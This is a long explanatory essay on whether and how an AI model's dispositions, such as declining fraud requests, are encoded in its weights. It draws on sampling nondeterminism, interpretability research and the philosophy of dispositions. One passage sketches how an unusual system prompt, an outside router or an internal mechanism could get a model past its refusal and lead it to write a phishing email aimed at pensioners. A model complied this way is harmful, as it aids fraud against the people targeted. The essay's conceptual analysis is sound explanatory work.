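# What it means for an AI system's disposition to be encoded in its weights

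## What it means for weights to fix a response

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its core is a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, over a vast number of examples, towards values that give better continuations. Once the model is in use, the weights stay the same from one request to the next.

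A model might refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, or agree too readily with users. Researchers often describe such tendencies as "encoded in the weights". These tendencies are dispositions. A disposition is how a system would respond in a given range of circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise.

The claim that a disposition is encoded in a model's weights has two readings. On the weak reading, the weights determine how the model would respond to any fully specified input, which is true of every disposition of every model. On the strong reading, a particular disposition has a compact basis in the weights that an inspector could find and reason from without testing every input. This may be true of one disposition and false of another in the same model. It is an easy mistake to establish the weak claim and then draw conclusions that require the strong one.

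### How a model computes a response

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Vocabularies usually contain tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The input, x, is the whole sequence of tokens that reaches the network. It includes the user's question, any instructions from the developer, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results the surrounding software has added.

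The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through its layers. Each layer multiplies them by weights and mixes in information from earlier positions in the text. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The weights stay the same from one request to the next, while the activations are computed anew for each input. A complete run, called a forward pass, ends with a score for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position.

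*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, works through a small example. The input is "refund order please", and the vocabulary has four tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, and deny the request. In the example, the forward pass reduces the input to two activations, 1.0 and 0.5. Each token has its own row of weights. The row for "look up the order" is (2.0, 1.0), so its score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other three tokens score 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. To turn the scores into probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

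Sampling then picks a token. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the conversion to probabilities. At 0.5 the leading candidate's probability rises to 0.869, and at 2.0 it falls to 0.453. At temperature zero, by convention, the program picks the token with the highest score. At any other temperature it draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of that interval contains the number. A draw of 0.70 would give "escalate the case". The draw comes from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic algorithm that starts from a number called the seed. The program appends the chosen token to the input and runs the network again.

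All of this fits in one line:

y = g(f_θ(x), s)

Here θ stands for the weights, f_θ for the forward pass with those weights, s for the seed and sampling settings, g for the sampling procedure, and y for the output token. Applying the formula repeatedly, with x one token longer each time, produces a whole response. Hydari and Iqbal show by induction that two copies of a model with the same weights, input and random state must produce the same text. Both copies produce the same first token, so they have the same input at the next step, and the same reasoning applies to every later token.

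### How little the weak sense says

The formula expresses the weak sense of "encoded", in which the weights, together with the architecture (the layout of operations that use the weights), the full input and the sampling settings, determine the response. A disposition that meets this condition is *fixed by the weights*. Every disposition meets it, and so does every lack of one. For example, if a model would never write a working computer virus, whatever the prompt, its weights fix that too.

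The weights of an untrained network also fix its responses. Because the weights are random, it answers any prompt with gibberish, but the same seed will reproduce the same gibberish. A lookup table that lists every prompt with its response fixes responses too. Nobody could build such a table, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000^20, or 10^100, prompts of exactly 20 tokens, while the observable universe holds roughly 10^80 atoms. The table is still a well-defined function, and its entries fix its responses in exactly the sense in which θ fixes a model's.

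A real network cannot be that table, because even hundreds of billions of weights are far too few to keep a separate record for each prompt. The same weights must therefore serve many prompts. This is only weak evidence of shared structure, since that many weights can also hold a great many special cases, so we cannot tell from the number of weights whether a particular disposition comes from shared structure or from special cases.

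The weak sense also applies whether or not the cases are related. The weights fix a model's responses to a thousand randomly chosen prompts just as much as they fix its readiness to admit a mistake.

### Chance, context and rounding

At any temperature above zero, the weights and the input fix only a probability for each token, and the random seed determines which token is sampled. A disposition of a sampled model is therefore usually best stated as a frequency. For example, the miniature support model denies the refund 1.9 per cent of the time at temperature 1, which would amount to about 19,000 denials in a million such requests.

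Context matters more in practice, because the weights fix a response to each input but don't determine which inputs the model receives. Many models now work as agents: software reads the model's output as an action, carries it out, and feeds the result back in as new input. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed doesn't stop a web page or a database row from changing. If an order database returns something different on a later run, the model receives a different input x, and one changed token in its output can lead to a different tool call and so to another change in x.

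At temperature zero there is no random draw, so the same prompt should give the same text every time, but because of rounding it often doesn't on shared servers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, as far as Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

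This happens because computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. In floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which its chips add up long sums. The tokens' scores then differ in their last digits. When two tokens score almost equally, that difference can change which one is chosen, after which the two runs continue different texts.

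Thinking Machines Lab found that the forward pass returns the same bits every time it is given exactly the same batch, so the variation did not come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought. When the team substituted routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical, though a test job that had taken 26 seconds now took 42. So the model's output in this experiment depended on how busy the server was, which a user cannot see, and was never random.

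Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran three small open models on the same texts and changed only the batch size. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, the change altered the first generated token for 2.1 per cent of texts. By the twentieth token, the two runs had produced different tokens for 25 per cent of texts. Khatri found no divergence in a 32-bit format. The study also tested probes, small models trained to predict a property of the text from the larger model's activations. When both runs had read identical text, only 0.076 per cent of the probes' predictions changed. The internal state, or at least the part of it that a probe measures, therefore changed much less than the wording.

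Differences in wording can still become differences in substance. Zhu (2026), in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, studied DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model that sends each token through six specialised sub-networks and adds up their outputs. Six terms can be added in 720 orders. Zhu varied only the order, at one layer, for a Chinese prompt that means "A friend phoned yesterday". Under one rounding scheme, the 720 orders fell into 360 equivalent pairs, of which 202 led to a continuation about layoffs, 113 to one about hiring, and 45 to something else. This result, from one independent researcher, shows that such divergence is possible, but not how often it happens in deployment. It also depended on the rounding scheme. Under one that reproduced the software's native results, reordering left the text unchanged in all 192 trials.

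To account for these effects, the formula needs one more term, e, for the details of execution (number format, software, hardware, batch). It becomes y = g(f_{θ,e}(x), s). These details hardly matter when one answer leads by a wide margin, but they can change the answer when A and B are nearly tied, so a flat claim that "the model would answer A" is then unreliable.

### What the weak sense secures

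Even the weak sense guarantees a fact of the matter for each fully specified input, including inputs that nobody has ever typed. Suppose an agent kept a password secret when a stranger asked for it, and an investigator wants to know whether it would have revealed the password if the stranger had claimed to be an administrator. For a human employee, that question may have no clear answer, and nobody can return the employee to that moment to find out. For a model, the investigator can write the altered prompt, specify everything else, and run it.

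Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, emphasize this access. They write that a network remains poorly understood even though it is a deterministic function whose output researchers can compute for any input and whose workings they can alter at any point. They also call experiments on networks perfectly reproducible. That claim is about right when the investigator fully controls the machine, but too strong for a shared server, as the Feynman prompt shows.

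The practical benefit is that an investigator can record what went into a run and replay it, perhaps with one thing changed. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the record should include the exact version of the weights, the raw bytes of the prompt, the software and driver versions, the type and number of processors, the number format, the state of any cache, the other requests in the batch and the state of the random-number generator. The paper warns that these controls are necessary but not sufficient. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) adds that a replay is valid only within one fixed combination of hardware and software.

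Within such a combination, though, exact repetition is possible. According to *BlockLock* (2026), a request receives bit-for-bit identical scores, whatever else is in its batch, if the batch's shape stays constant, the operations repeat exactly, and cached results are passed along faithfully. For agents, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) recommends recording every outside input and reports that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed replays exactly.

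*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser form of replay to check whether a company that hosts a model is running the model it advertises. The verifier takes the provider's text and seed and recomputes, token by token, what the advertised weights would have produced. When the provider ran the advertised model, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched despite rounding differences. When the provider had secretly compressed the weights to 4 bits each, the verifier could detect this from the mismatches almost perfectly within 300 tokens. So with the seed fixed, the weights determine the text closely enough that a modest change to them is detectable.

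None of this helps anyone predict the response to an untested input. Each replay shows the response to one input out of 10^100 or more, and the fact that weights fix responses in the weak sense doesn't justify extending that result to any other input.

### Two machines that test for even numbers

A toy example shows what the strong sense adds. Two machines each accept a whole number from 0 to 999 and light a lamp if the number is even. One stores a list of all 1,000 answers. The other checks whether the last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Nobody could tell them apart by typing in numbers. More generally, many algorithms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, so success at a task does not reveal how the system does it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a common motive for looking inside networks.

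Both machines have their responses fixed in the weak sense, although the last-digit machine stores no entry for 346. It works out the answer when someone types the number, and its construction already determined what that answer would be. A response can therefore be fixed without being stored. The same is true of a language model that meets a situation nobody foresaw and writes three pages of reasoning before it acts. Its conclusion may not exist anywhere until those pages do, but the weights, the input and the seed still determine it. The objection that a model "decides on the spot" only denies that the answer is stored, and the weak sense doesn't require storage. Nor does "fixed" imply that someone could find the answer by searching the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that networks memorise some answers and learn genuine algorithms for others.

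The strong sense asks for three things at once, and they can come apart.

One is a common cause, meaning a single internal state or structure that helps explain the whole family of responses. Philosophers call the property that causes the responses the disposition's causal basis. The natural test is to interfere with the mechanism. Damaging the part of the last-digit machine that recognises a final 6 makes a hundred answers go wrong together, whereas corrupting the list machine's entry for 346 leaves the other 999 answers unchanged.

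Another is a short description of that cause, much shorter than a list of the responses it explains. A short description of the responses themselves isn't enough. The list machine's answers are easy to describe because they simply alternate, but that description leaves out the 1,000 separate entries that produce them, any of which could fail alone. A different machine might send every number through one tangled circuit that takes more space to describe than the list would. Its answers would have a common cause, but knowing that cause would give an inspector no shorter way to describe the machine's behaviour. There is more than one technical way to measure the length of a description.

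The remaining requirement is that an inspector can find the basis and work out what follows from it with less computation than running every case would take. A short description doesn't ensure this. For example, a short program can make a machine light its lamp if the nth decimal digit of π is even, but nobody knows a general method for finding out whether the lamp ever lights for ten values of n in a row without computing the digits, which means running the machine. In other cases, the obstacle may be finding the basis. A last-digit test could be spread over thousands of components that no one recognises as a last-digit test. Whether a basis is readable therefore depends on who the inspector is and what resources they have, and a claim of readability should state both.

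Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that looks for such bases, explaining a network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. The paper traces the field to the hypothesis that networks cope with new cases because the same computation serves many cases. One of its examples is a small network that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, by a method based on Fourier transforms, which decompose a signal into waves. This method was the common cause of the network's answers, and researchers understood it only in retrospect.

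Whether that success generalises is an open question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term Principle of Explanatory Optimism for the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it holds. The conjecture could fail for a given disposition even if that disposition had a single cause with a short description.

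A good score for the readability of a model's parts is also weak evidence that an inspector has found anything that training put there. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights in language models of 70 million to about 7 billion weights with random numbers. They then applied a popular method that splits activations into components, has another language model describe each component, and scores how well the description identifies the text on which the component is active. In many settings, particularly at the larger sizes, the randomized models scored about as well as the trained ones. The components did differ in the range of tokens they responded to. In the trained models this range widened in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the randomized models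 most components stayed tied to one token or a few.

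## Dispositions and the properties that cause them

Philosophers have long studied dispositions, mostly with examples such as a fragile glass or a live wire. Two of their debates also apply to an AI system's weights. One is about what must be true of a thing for it to have a disposition, given that the disposition may never show itself. The other is about whether every disposition must have a causal basis, and how a disposition is related to its basis.

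Everyday words for dispositions are imprecise. It is unclear, for example, whether something that breaks when twisted rather than struck is fragile, or whether a house of cards that collapses has broken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) therefore distinguishes conventional dispositions, which have everyday names, from canonical ones, which are described by a stimulus condition and a manifestation, such as the disposition to dissolve when put into water. Philosophers usually analyse canonical dispositions and treat translating everyday words into that form as a separate task.

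### The simple analysis and its counterexamples

The simple conditional analysis, which Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed, takes one line:

x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M if C were the case.

The word "would" is essential to the simple analysis. Rudolf Carnap had tried to do without it, using the rule that if someone puts a thing into water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. That rule doesn't determine whether a sugar lump is soluble if nobody ever puts it into water. The simple analysis does, and it also covers prompts that nobody has typed.

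C. B. Martin published a counterexample to the simple analysis in 1994. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. In Martin's example, a dead wire is attached to an electro-fink, a device that senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just in time. Current would flow if a conductor touched this wire, so the simple analysis wrongly counts it as live. The device can also run in reverse, making a live wire go dead whenever a conductor approaches, and the analysis then wrongly counts the live wire as dead. In general, a fink adds or removes a disposition in the very circumstances that would test it. David Lewis points out in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that an ordinary fast circuit breaker can serve as the reverse device, provided that the manifestation in question is enough current for long enough to electrocute someone.

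A mask leaves the disposition in place and blocks its effect. The standard example, from Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird, is a fragile glass inside protective packing. The glass is still fragile, but it wouldn't break if someone struck it, because the packing would absorb the blow.

A mimic produces the manifestation of a disposition in a thing that lacks that disposition. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and the Hater of Styrofoam, who is within earshot, tears the dish apart on hearing it. The dish would break if struck, but nobody would call it fragile.

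Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by denying these verdicts. On their view, the packed glass is disposed to break when someone strikes it without packing, but not simply when someone strikes it, and the simple analysis gets both claims right. Alan Hájek agrees with them about finks, masks and mimics, but in *Minkish dispositions* he offers a different kind of counterexample to the simple analysis.

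Lewis answers this defence with the principle that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that they depend on the thing itself and not on its surroundings. He imagines a sorcerer who decides to protect a glass by casting a spell the moment anyone strikes it. Until then the sorcerer does nothing, so the glass is still an exact duplicate of others from the same production line. Those glasses are fragile, so this one must be fragile too, even though it wouldn't break if struck.

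The principle also has apparent counterexamples. Sydney Shoemaker noted that his front-door key would lose its disposition to open his door if someone changed the lock, even if the key itself stayed the same.

### Lewis's repair and the proportion analysis

Lewis proposed a longer condition. In a slightly simplified form:

x is disposed to M when C if and only if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if C held and x kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause x to M.

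This analysis works for finks. The live wire attached to the reverse electro-fink has free electrons, and if it kept them while a conductor touched it, current would flow. So the wire is live under this analysis, even though the device would stop the current.

Masks and mimics cause more trouble for Lewis's analysis. The packed glass keeps its molecular structure throughout the blow and still doesn't break. The styrofoam dish keeps the structure that makes the sound, and that structure is one of the causes of its breaking, so the condition seems to count the dish as disposed to break. Lewis suggested writing the absence of packing into the stimulus condition, and requiring that a fragile thing break by a direct and standard process. But if we can describe the packed glass as disposed to break only without packing, it's hard to see why Choi and Gundersen can't describe the finkish wire in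 the same way. Busck Gundersen (2017) examined a range of such defences and concluded that none saves Lewis's analysis, because some fail and the others threaten to make his amendments redundant.

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, gave up the search for a single conditional, partly because dispositions come in degrees. One glass can be more fragile than another, but a glass either would break in a given situation or would not. They also objected that a sturdy block might have an Achilles' heel, a weak spot where one exact blow would break it, without being fragile. They proposed that x is disposed to M in C if and only if x would M in some suitable proportion of C-cases, which are scenarios specific enough to settle everything that could affect the outcome. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, argues that the cases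 must be maximally specific for the proposal to work.

The packed glass is no longer a problem, because it would break in many cases where someone strikes it without the packing. But "proportion" is hard to define here. There are infinitely many ways to strike a glass, and infinitely many of them break it, so counting cases doesn't give a fraction. Some cases also matter more than others, and how much more depends on the context.

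For a language model, half of this difficulty disappears. Its vocabulary is finite and its input has a maximum length, so there are finitely many possible inputs. The possible seeds are finite in number too, and so are the settings of a given machine. Let m(c) be 1 if the model produces the manifestation in case c and 0 if it doesn't, and let w(c) be the importance of that case, with all the values of w adding up to 1. The strength of the disposition is then

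Σ w(c) · m(c), summed over every case c in C,

and the model has the disposition if the sum exceeds a threshold that the context sets.

The strength of a disposition can depend heavily on the choice of w. Suppose that a model complies with one in a thousand of the fraud requests that ordinary users write. If w matches those requests, the strength of the model's disposition to decline is 0.999. If w matches those of a determined swindler who rewords his request until something works, the strength could be close to zero, even though the model's weights are the same. Two people may therefore agree about how the model responds to every request but disagree about whether it is disposed to decline, because they made different choices of w.

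### One disposition or many

Most philosophers accept that some dispositions are multi-track, meaning they have more than one pair of stimulus condition and manifestation. Ryle introduced the idea in 1949, and Bird and Barbara Vetter have developed it since. An electron's charge disposes it to undergo a different force at each distance from another charge. Fragility is plausibly a disposition to break when struck, twisted or shaken.

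We can easily count too many tracks when a word's meaning changes with context. "Poisonous" usually means poisonous to humans, but a vet may use it to mean poisonous to dogs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these are two dispositions that share a word, so we have to hold the context fixed to show that a disposition is multi-track.

E. J. Lowe denies that any disposition can be multi-track. If he is right, "fragility" names either several dispositions or one with a single, more general stimulus. Vetter argues instead that the stimulus conditions of ordinary dispositions are so varied, with no privileged group among them, that we should stop using them to tell dispositions apart. On her view, to be fragile is to have a high enough degree of the ability to break, whatever the cause.

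A model's readiness to decline fraud requests would have very many tracks. People ask for forged invoices, fake charity appeals and letters from invented lawyers, in dozens of languages. The model may respond with a flat no, an offer of legitimate help, or a question about what the document is for. Lowe would have to count either many dispositions or one very general one, while Ryle could count one disposition with many tracks. Neither way of counting shows whether the refusals have anything in common inside the model.

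### A model that declines to help with fraud

In canonical form, this disposition has a stimulus condition, C, and a manifestation, M. C is that a user asks for help defrauding someone of money and the input makes this purpose clear. M is that the model declines and supplies nothing the user could use for the fraud. Suppose that M occurs in 99.9 per cent of cases where C holds, weighted by how often ordinary users make each request.

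Now suppose that a developer adds an unusual system prompt (instructions placed before the user's text). It tells the model to reply only by filling in a form, whose only fields are the subject and body of an email. A user asks for a message that will trick pensioners into revealing their bank details, and the model fills in the form. Its weights have not changed. If the part of the network that normally leads to a refusal was active as usual, but the demand for a completed form overrode it, then the system prompt was a mask, like the packing around the glass. Choi and Gundersen would say instead that the model is disposed to decline only without such a prompt, a description that fits all the same outputs.

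The surrounding software can produce the other counterexamples. Suppose it detects requests for help with fraud and passes them to a different set of weights that always complies. It then works like the sorcerer, because it changes what the user is dealing with at the moment of the test, while the original weights remain as disposed to decline as any other copy of them. A filter that replaces fraudulent emails with a polite refusal is a mimic, because the user sees refusals even though the model is disposed to comply.

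An intrinsic fink would be part of the model itself. Nothing the user types can remove a pattern of weights, but activations change with each token. For example, a model might compute a pattern of activations, G, at every token of an ordinary conversation, and G together with a harmful request might cause a refusal. If another part of the network detected signs of fraud and suppressed G from that point on, the model would refuse to explain nerve agents but comply with requests for help with fraud. An inspector who paused the model one token before a fraud request would find G in place and might expect a refusal.

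Philosophers disagree about whether this model is disposed, at that moment, to decline the fraud request. Choi compares two examples. A triangle with an intrinsic property that would turn it into a rectangle if anyone began to count its corners is still plainly a triangle. But Choi says that an object is not fragile if it has the microstructure of a fragile glass and a further intrinsic property that would destroy that microstructure the instant anyone struck it. Toby Handfield draws the general rule that an intrinsic fink can coexist with a categorical (non-dispositional) property it would remove, but not with a disposition it would remove. By this rule, the model never had the disposition to decline fraud requests, because its own construction ensures that it would comply.

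Randolph Clarke, Michael Fara and several others reject the rule. One reason to doubt it is that Choi's unbreakable object shares almost all its intrinsic properties with a fragile glass, including the microstructure that makes the glass fragile. Lewis considered a similar proposal, that a thing never had a disposition if its own nature would make it lose that disposition, and remarked in passing that he disagreed. On his analysis, the model is also disposed to decline, because G and the request would together cause a refusal if G stayed in place.

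Clarke's side has an argument in the model's case that it doesn't have in the case of glass. If an engineer disabled the part that suppresses G, the refusals would appear without anyone adding a mechanism for them, so something that can produce refusal was evidently there already. Choi could reply that many things would behave differently if their internal parts were altered, and that we don't usually credit them with dispositions for that reason.

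If a disposition is how a system would respond, Choi's verdict is right about the whole model, since the whole model would comply. Lewis's verdict correctly describes one of its parts. In practice, it would be a mistake to infer a refusal from the presence of G without checking for anything that would remove G.

### Three theses about causal bases

All these cases depend on the difference between a disposition and whatever produces its manifestation. In *Three theses about dispositions*, Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982) argued that every disposition has a causal basis, that the basis is distinct from the disposition, and that the disposition itself causes nothing.

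"Three Theses about Dispositions" defines a causal basis as the property, or complex of properties, that together with the stimulus is a causally operative sufficient condition for the manifestation. If the disposition is probabilistic, the basis need only be sufficient for the manifestation to have the relevant chance of occurring. The definition therefore suits a model that samples its words.

Prior and colleagues' argument for the causal thesis, that every disposition has a causal basis, starts with someone knocking an object in a deterministic world, where it is already determined whether the object will break. If it doesn't break, it isn't fragile. If it does, some earlier condition was sufficient to produce the breaking. So any fragile object has a causal basis for its fragility. Lewis found this argument convincing, although he noted that it assumes the simple analysis. He thought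 the assumption did little harm, because most fragile things would break if struck. Hauska, in *In defence of causal bases* (2008), also argues that all dispositions have bases, but criticises Prior and colleagues' argument for this.

The distinctness thesis rests partly on the fact that the same disposition can have different bases. Some things are fragile because their atoms are irregularly arranged, and others because the bonds between their molecules are weak. If fragility were identical with each of these properties, they would be identical with each other, and they aren't. Another argument uses Saul Kripke's idea that the name of a property picks out the same property in every possible world. If "brittleness" and "microstructure so-and-so" named the same property, they would do so in every possible world. But brittleness could have had a different basis, so they name different properties.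 Prior and Jackson concluded that a disposition is a second-order property, the property of having some property that causes the characteristic behavior.

The impotence thesis follows from the other two if we also assume that an event doesn't have two operative sufficient causes. The blow and the basis are already enough to explain the breaking, and the disposition is a different property from the basis, so the disposition doesn't cause the breaking. Jonathan Schaffer denies the assumption and thinks events routinely have two such causes. For example, when a large round rock breaks a window, either half of the rock would have been enough to break it.

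D. M. Armstrong agreed that dispositions have causal bases, but he held that they are identical to those bases. On his view, fragility is by definition whatever property plays a certain causal role. The microstructure plays that role, so fragility is the microstructure, and it causes breakings because the microstructure does. The drawback is that fragility can then be different properties in different objects. Stephen Mumford tried to avoid this by identifying only instances, so that a particular glass's fragility is that glass's microstructure, without implying anything about fragility in general.

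As Max Kistler observes in *The Material Mind*, Armstrong and his opponents agree that the microscopic properties do all the causing, and differ only over whether the disposition also counts as a cause. Kistler argues that a large-scale disposition can be a cause in its own right while remaining distinct from its basis. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, also argues that dispositions can be causes. She later surveyed theories of causal relevance and found no clear reason in the most plausible ones to exclude dispositions.

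An older objection comes from Molière, whose comic doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". "The model declined because it is disposed to decline" sounds just as empty. Kistler replies that a fragile vase can survive a fall onto a hard floor, for example if the floor rests on springs. Its breaking is therefore contingent, and its fragility may be among the causes. The sentence about the model also conveys a little, since it implies that the refusal didn't come from an outside filter. But it doesn't help an inspector predict whether the model will decline a new request. For that, the inspector would need to know something about the disposition's basis.

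Jennifer McKitrick has also argued, against the causal thesis, that there could be bare dispositions, which have no basis distinct from themselves. Michael Smith and Daniel Stoljar object that this would commit us to bare similarities between possible worlds. She answers that it wouldn't, and that anyone who accepts bare dispositions could accept such similarities too. The most popular argument for bare dispositions comes from physics. Electrons seem to have no parts, and so no smaller structure to serve as a basis, and physicists characterise them by charge and spin, which are dispositions to respond to fields and other particles. Neil Williams replies that an electron without parts could still have categorical properties of its own. Physicists may speak only of dispositions because all they can do with a particle is bombard it and see how it reacts.

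Tugby (2010), in *Pandispositionalism*, studies the most extreme position in this family, that all natural properties are irreducibly dispositional. Armstrong objected that each manifestation in such a world would only be the acquisition of another disposition, so things would be forever re-packing their bags and never travelling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quiddistically Different Worlds, Irremediable Ignorance, and Regress of Powers* describes a reply by Bird, who used graph theory to argue that the pattern of relations among dispositions could be enough to tell them all apart, though Lowe was not persuaded.

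We don't need to settle this dispute to understand the dispositions of language models. Hydari and Iqbal's proof about identical copies of a model rules out two models that differ only in their dispositions. So a model's disposition to decline fraud has a causal basis, whether or not the dispositions of electrons do.

### Whether weights are a categorical basis

It is less clear that the weights are that basis, or that we should call them categorical. Roundness is a typical categorical property, because whether a ball is round depends on where its surface lies, not on what would happen to the ball in other circumstances. A weight looks similar, because the value of an entry in a file, such as 0.37, is a fact about the file as it stands. Weights even pass Handfield's test, because if a model's own software would overwrite that entry as soon as anyone tried to read it, the entry would still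 have been 0.37 until then.

A weight of 0.37 affects the text only when a program multiplies something by it, and the architecture determines what that is. If a program read the same file with the rows and columns of each square table swapped, the model would probably write nonsense. So the weights and the request are not sufficient for a refusal, and by Prior and colleagues' definition the weights are only part of the causal basis of the disposition to refuse.

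One way to accommodate this is to treat the architecture like a law of nature. Lewis claimed only that duplicates are disposed alike when they obey the same laws, and he noted that causation depends on the laws of nature. Similarly, two copies of a set of weights are disposed alike when they run under the same architecture. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can easily change an architecture but can't change the laws of nature.

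Shoemaker's key is a closer match, because the weights stand to the architecture roughly as the key stands to the lock, and changing either can alter what happens. Some philosophers say that the key is disposed only to open locks of a certain type, and that it keeps this disposition when someone changes the lock. McKitrick accepts that some dispositions, such as visibility and vulnerability, are extrinsic. For a model, it is simplest to ascribe the disposition to the weights and architecture together. This adds little to the description, since the code for an architecture is tiny compared with billions of weights. The input, sampling settings and details of execution then count as circumstances.

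Calling the weights "categorical" is also open to dispute. D. H. Mellor pointed out that even triangularity supports a conditional: if someone correctly counted the corners of a triangle, the result would be three. Similarly, if a program correctly read a weight of 0.37, it would return 0.37. In a computer's working memory, that weight is usually stored as electric charge, the favourite example of those who think that the basic properties of matter are dispositions. Pandispositionalists, who think that all properties are dispositions, would therefore deny that the weights are categorical. An inspector would find the same numbers whether or not pandispositionalism is true, so the neutral term "causal basis" is better.

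### From a causal basis to a compact one

Even if the disposition to decline fraud has a causal basis in the weights and architecture, the argument for the causal thesis doesn't support the further claim that an inspector could find that basis and describe it briefly. The argument covers one object and one knock, and its conclusion is that something was sufficient to produce that breaking. Applied to a model, it shows that in each case c in which the model declines, some property B_c joins with c to cause the refusal, but not that the property is the same in every case.

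We can always manufacture a single basis by joining these properties together:

B* = B_1 and B_2 and … and B_n.

Prior and colleagues allow a basis to be a complex of properties and put no limit on its size, so B* appears to qualify. One could object that most of B* does nothing in any given case and so isn't "causally operative". The disposition would then have n bases instead of one large one, which wouldn't make the inspector's job easier. The even-number machine that works from a stored list has a basis of this kind.

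Lewis's analysis is no more demanding, since it requires only some intrinsic property B, however complicated. Manley and Wasserman's analysis doesn't include a basis, so a model satisfies it by declining in enough cases, whatever the reason in each.

A real disposition could also have a mixed basis. Suppose a model declines to write a phishing email because part of the network detects an intention to deceive. It declines to forge an invoice because its training included thousands of nearly identical requests. It declines to design a pyramid scheme because the phrase "pyramid scheme" alone triggers a refusal, so it also refuses a history student who asks about the Albanian pyramid schemes of the 1990s. The three refusals may be worded identically. A researcher who found only the deception detector would have found a compact basis for part of the disposition, and could easily mistake it for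 the whole basis.

Even a successful prediction wouldn't rule out that mistake. Lewis describes a glass that is fragile because of one property, B1, but would lose B1 and gain a different basis for its fragility, B2, as soon as someone struck it. The glass would break, as anyone who had examined B1 would expect, but B1 would not cause the break. Similarly, an inspector might find a structure that could cause refusals in a model that actually refuses through a different mechanism. The inspector would correctly predict the refusals but still wouldn't know what to expect if that mechanism failed.

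Gareth Evans and Martin Davies asked what it is for a speaker to know a rule of grammar without being able to state it. They required a single causal state behind the whole family of responses, which is a stricter condition than having a causal basis in this permissive sense.

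## One common cause or many separate ones

Evans and Davies were answering a challenge from Quine. Noam Chomsky had proposed that speakers know the grammar of their language tacitly, which would explain how they produce correct sentences although few of them can state the rules. Quine objected in 1970 that he understood only two relations between behaviour and a rule. Behaviour fits a rule when the rule describes it truly, and a rule guides behaviour when the person knows the rule and can state it. Chomsky needed a relation stronger than fitting that didn't require speakers to be able to state the rules. But two different sets of rules can allow exactly the same sentences, so if a speaker can't state either set, nothing seems to determine which one she has internalised.

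Quine left room for an answer, but he wanted the difference to show up in the speaker's dispositions. It can't show up in her judgments about which sentences are correct, because the two sets of rules agree on all of those.

The same puzzle applies to the model that declines to help with fraud. The single rule "refuse to help anyone cheat people out of money" may describe its refusals perfectly, but so may a long list of requests, each marked "refuse".

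### A language with a hundred sentences

Evans invented a tiny language to show what the difference could be, and Davies used it in papers from 1987 and 1989. The language has ten names, a to j, and ten predicates, F to O. Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, which gives 100 sentences. The name a refers to John and b to Harry, while F means "is bald" and G means "is happy", so Fa means that John is bald and Gb means that Harry is happy.

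One theory of this language is a list of 100 axioms, one for each sentence. Another has 20 axioms, one for each name and each predicate, together with a rule for joining them. It arrives at the meaning of Fa in steps:

- The name a refers to John.
- F is true of a thing if and only if that thing is bald.
- A sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of whatever its name refers to.
- So Fa is true if and only if John is bald.

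The two theories assign the same meanings to all 100 sentences, and a speaker who had memorised the list would translate them just as well as one who had learned the parts. Evans replied to Quine that the two speakers would still differ in what causes their responses. Someone who tacitly knows the axiom for *a* has a single state that helps explain her responses to all ten sentences containing *a*. The memoriser has a separate state for each sentence, 100 in all.

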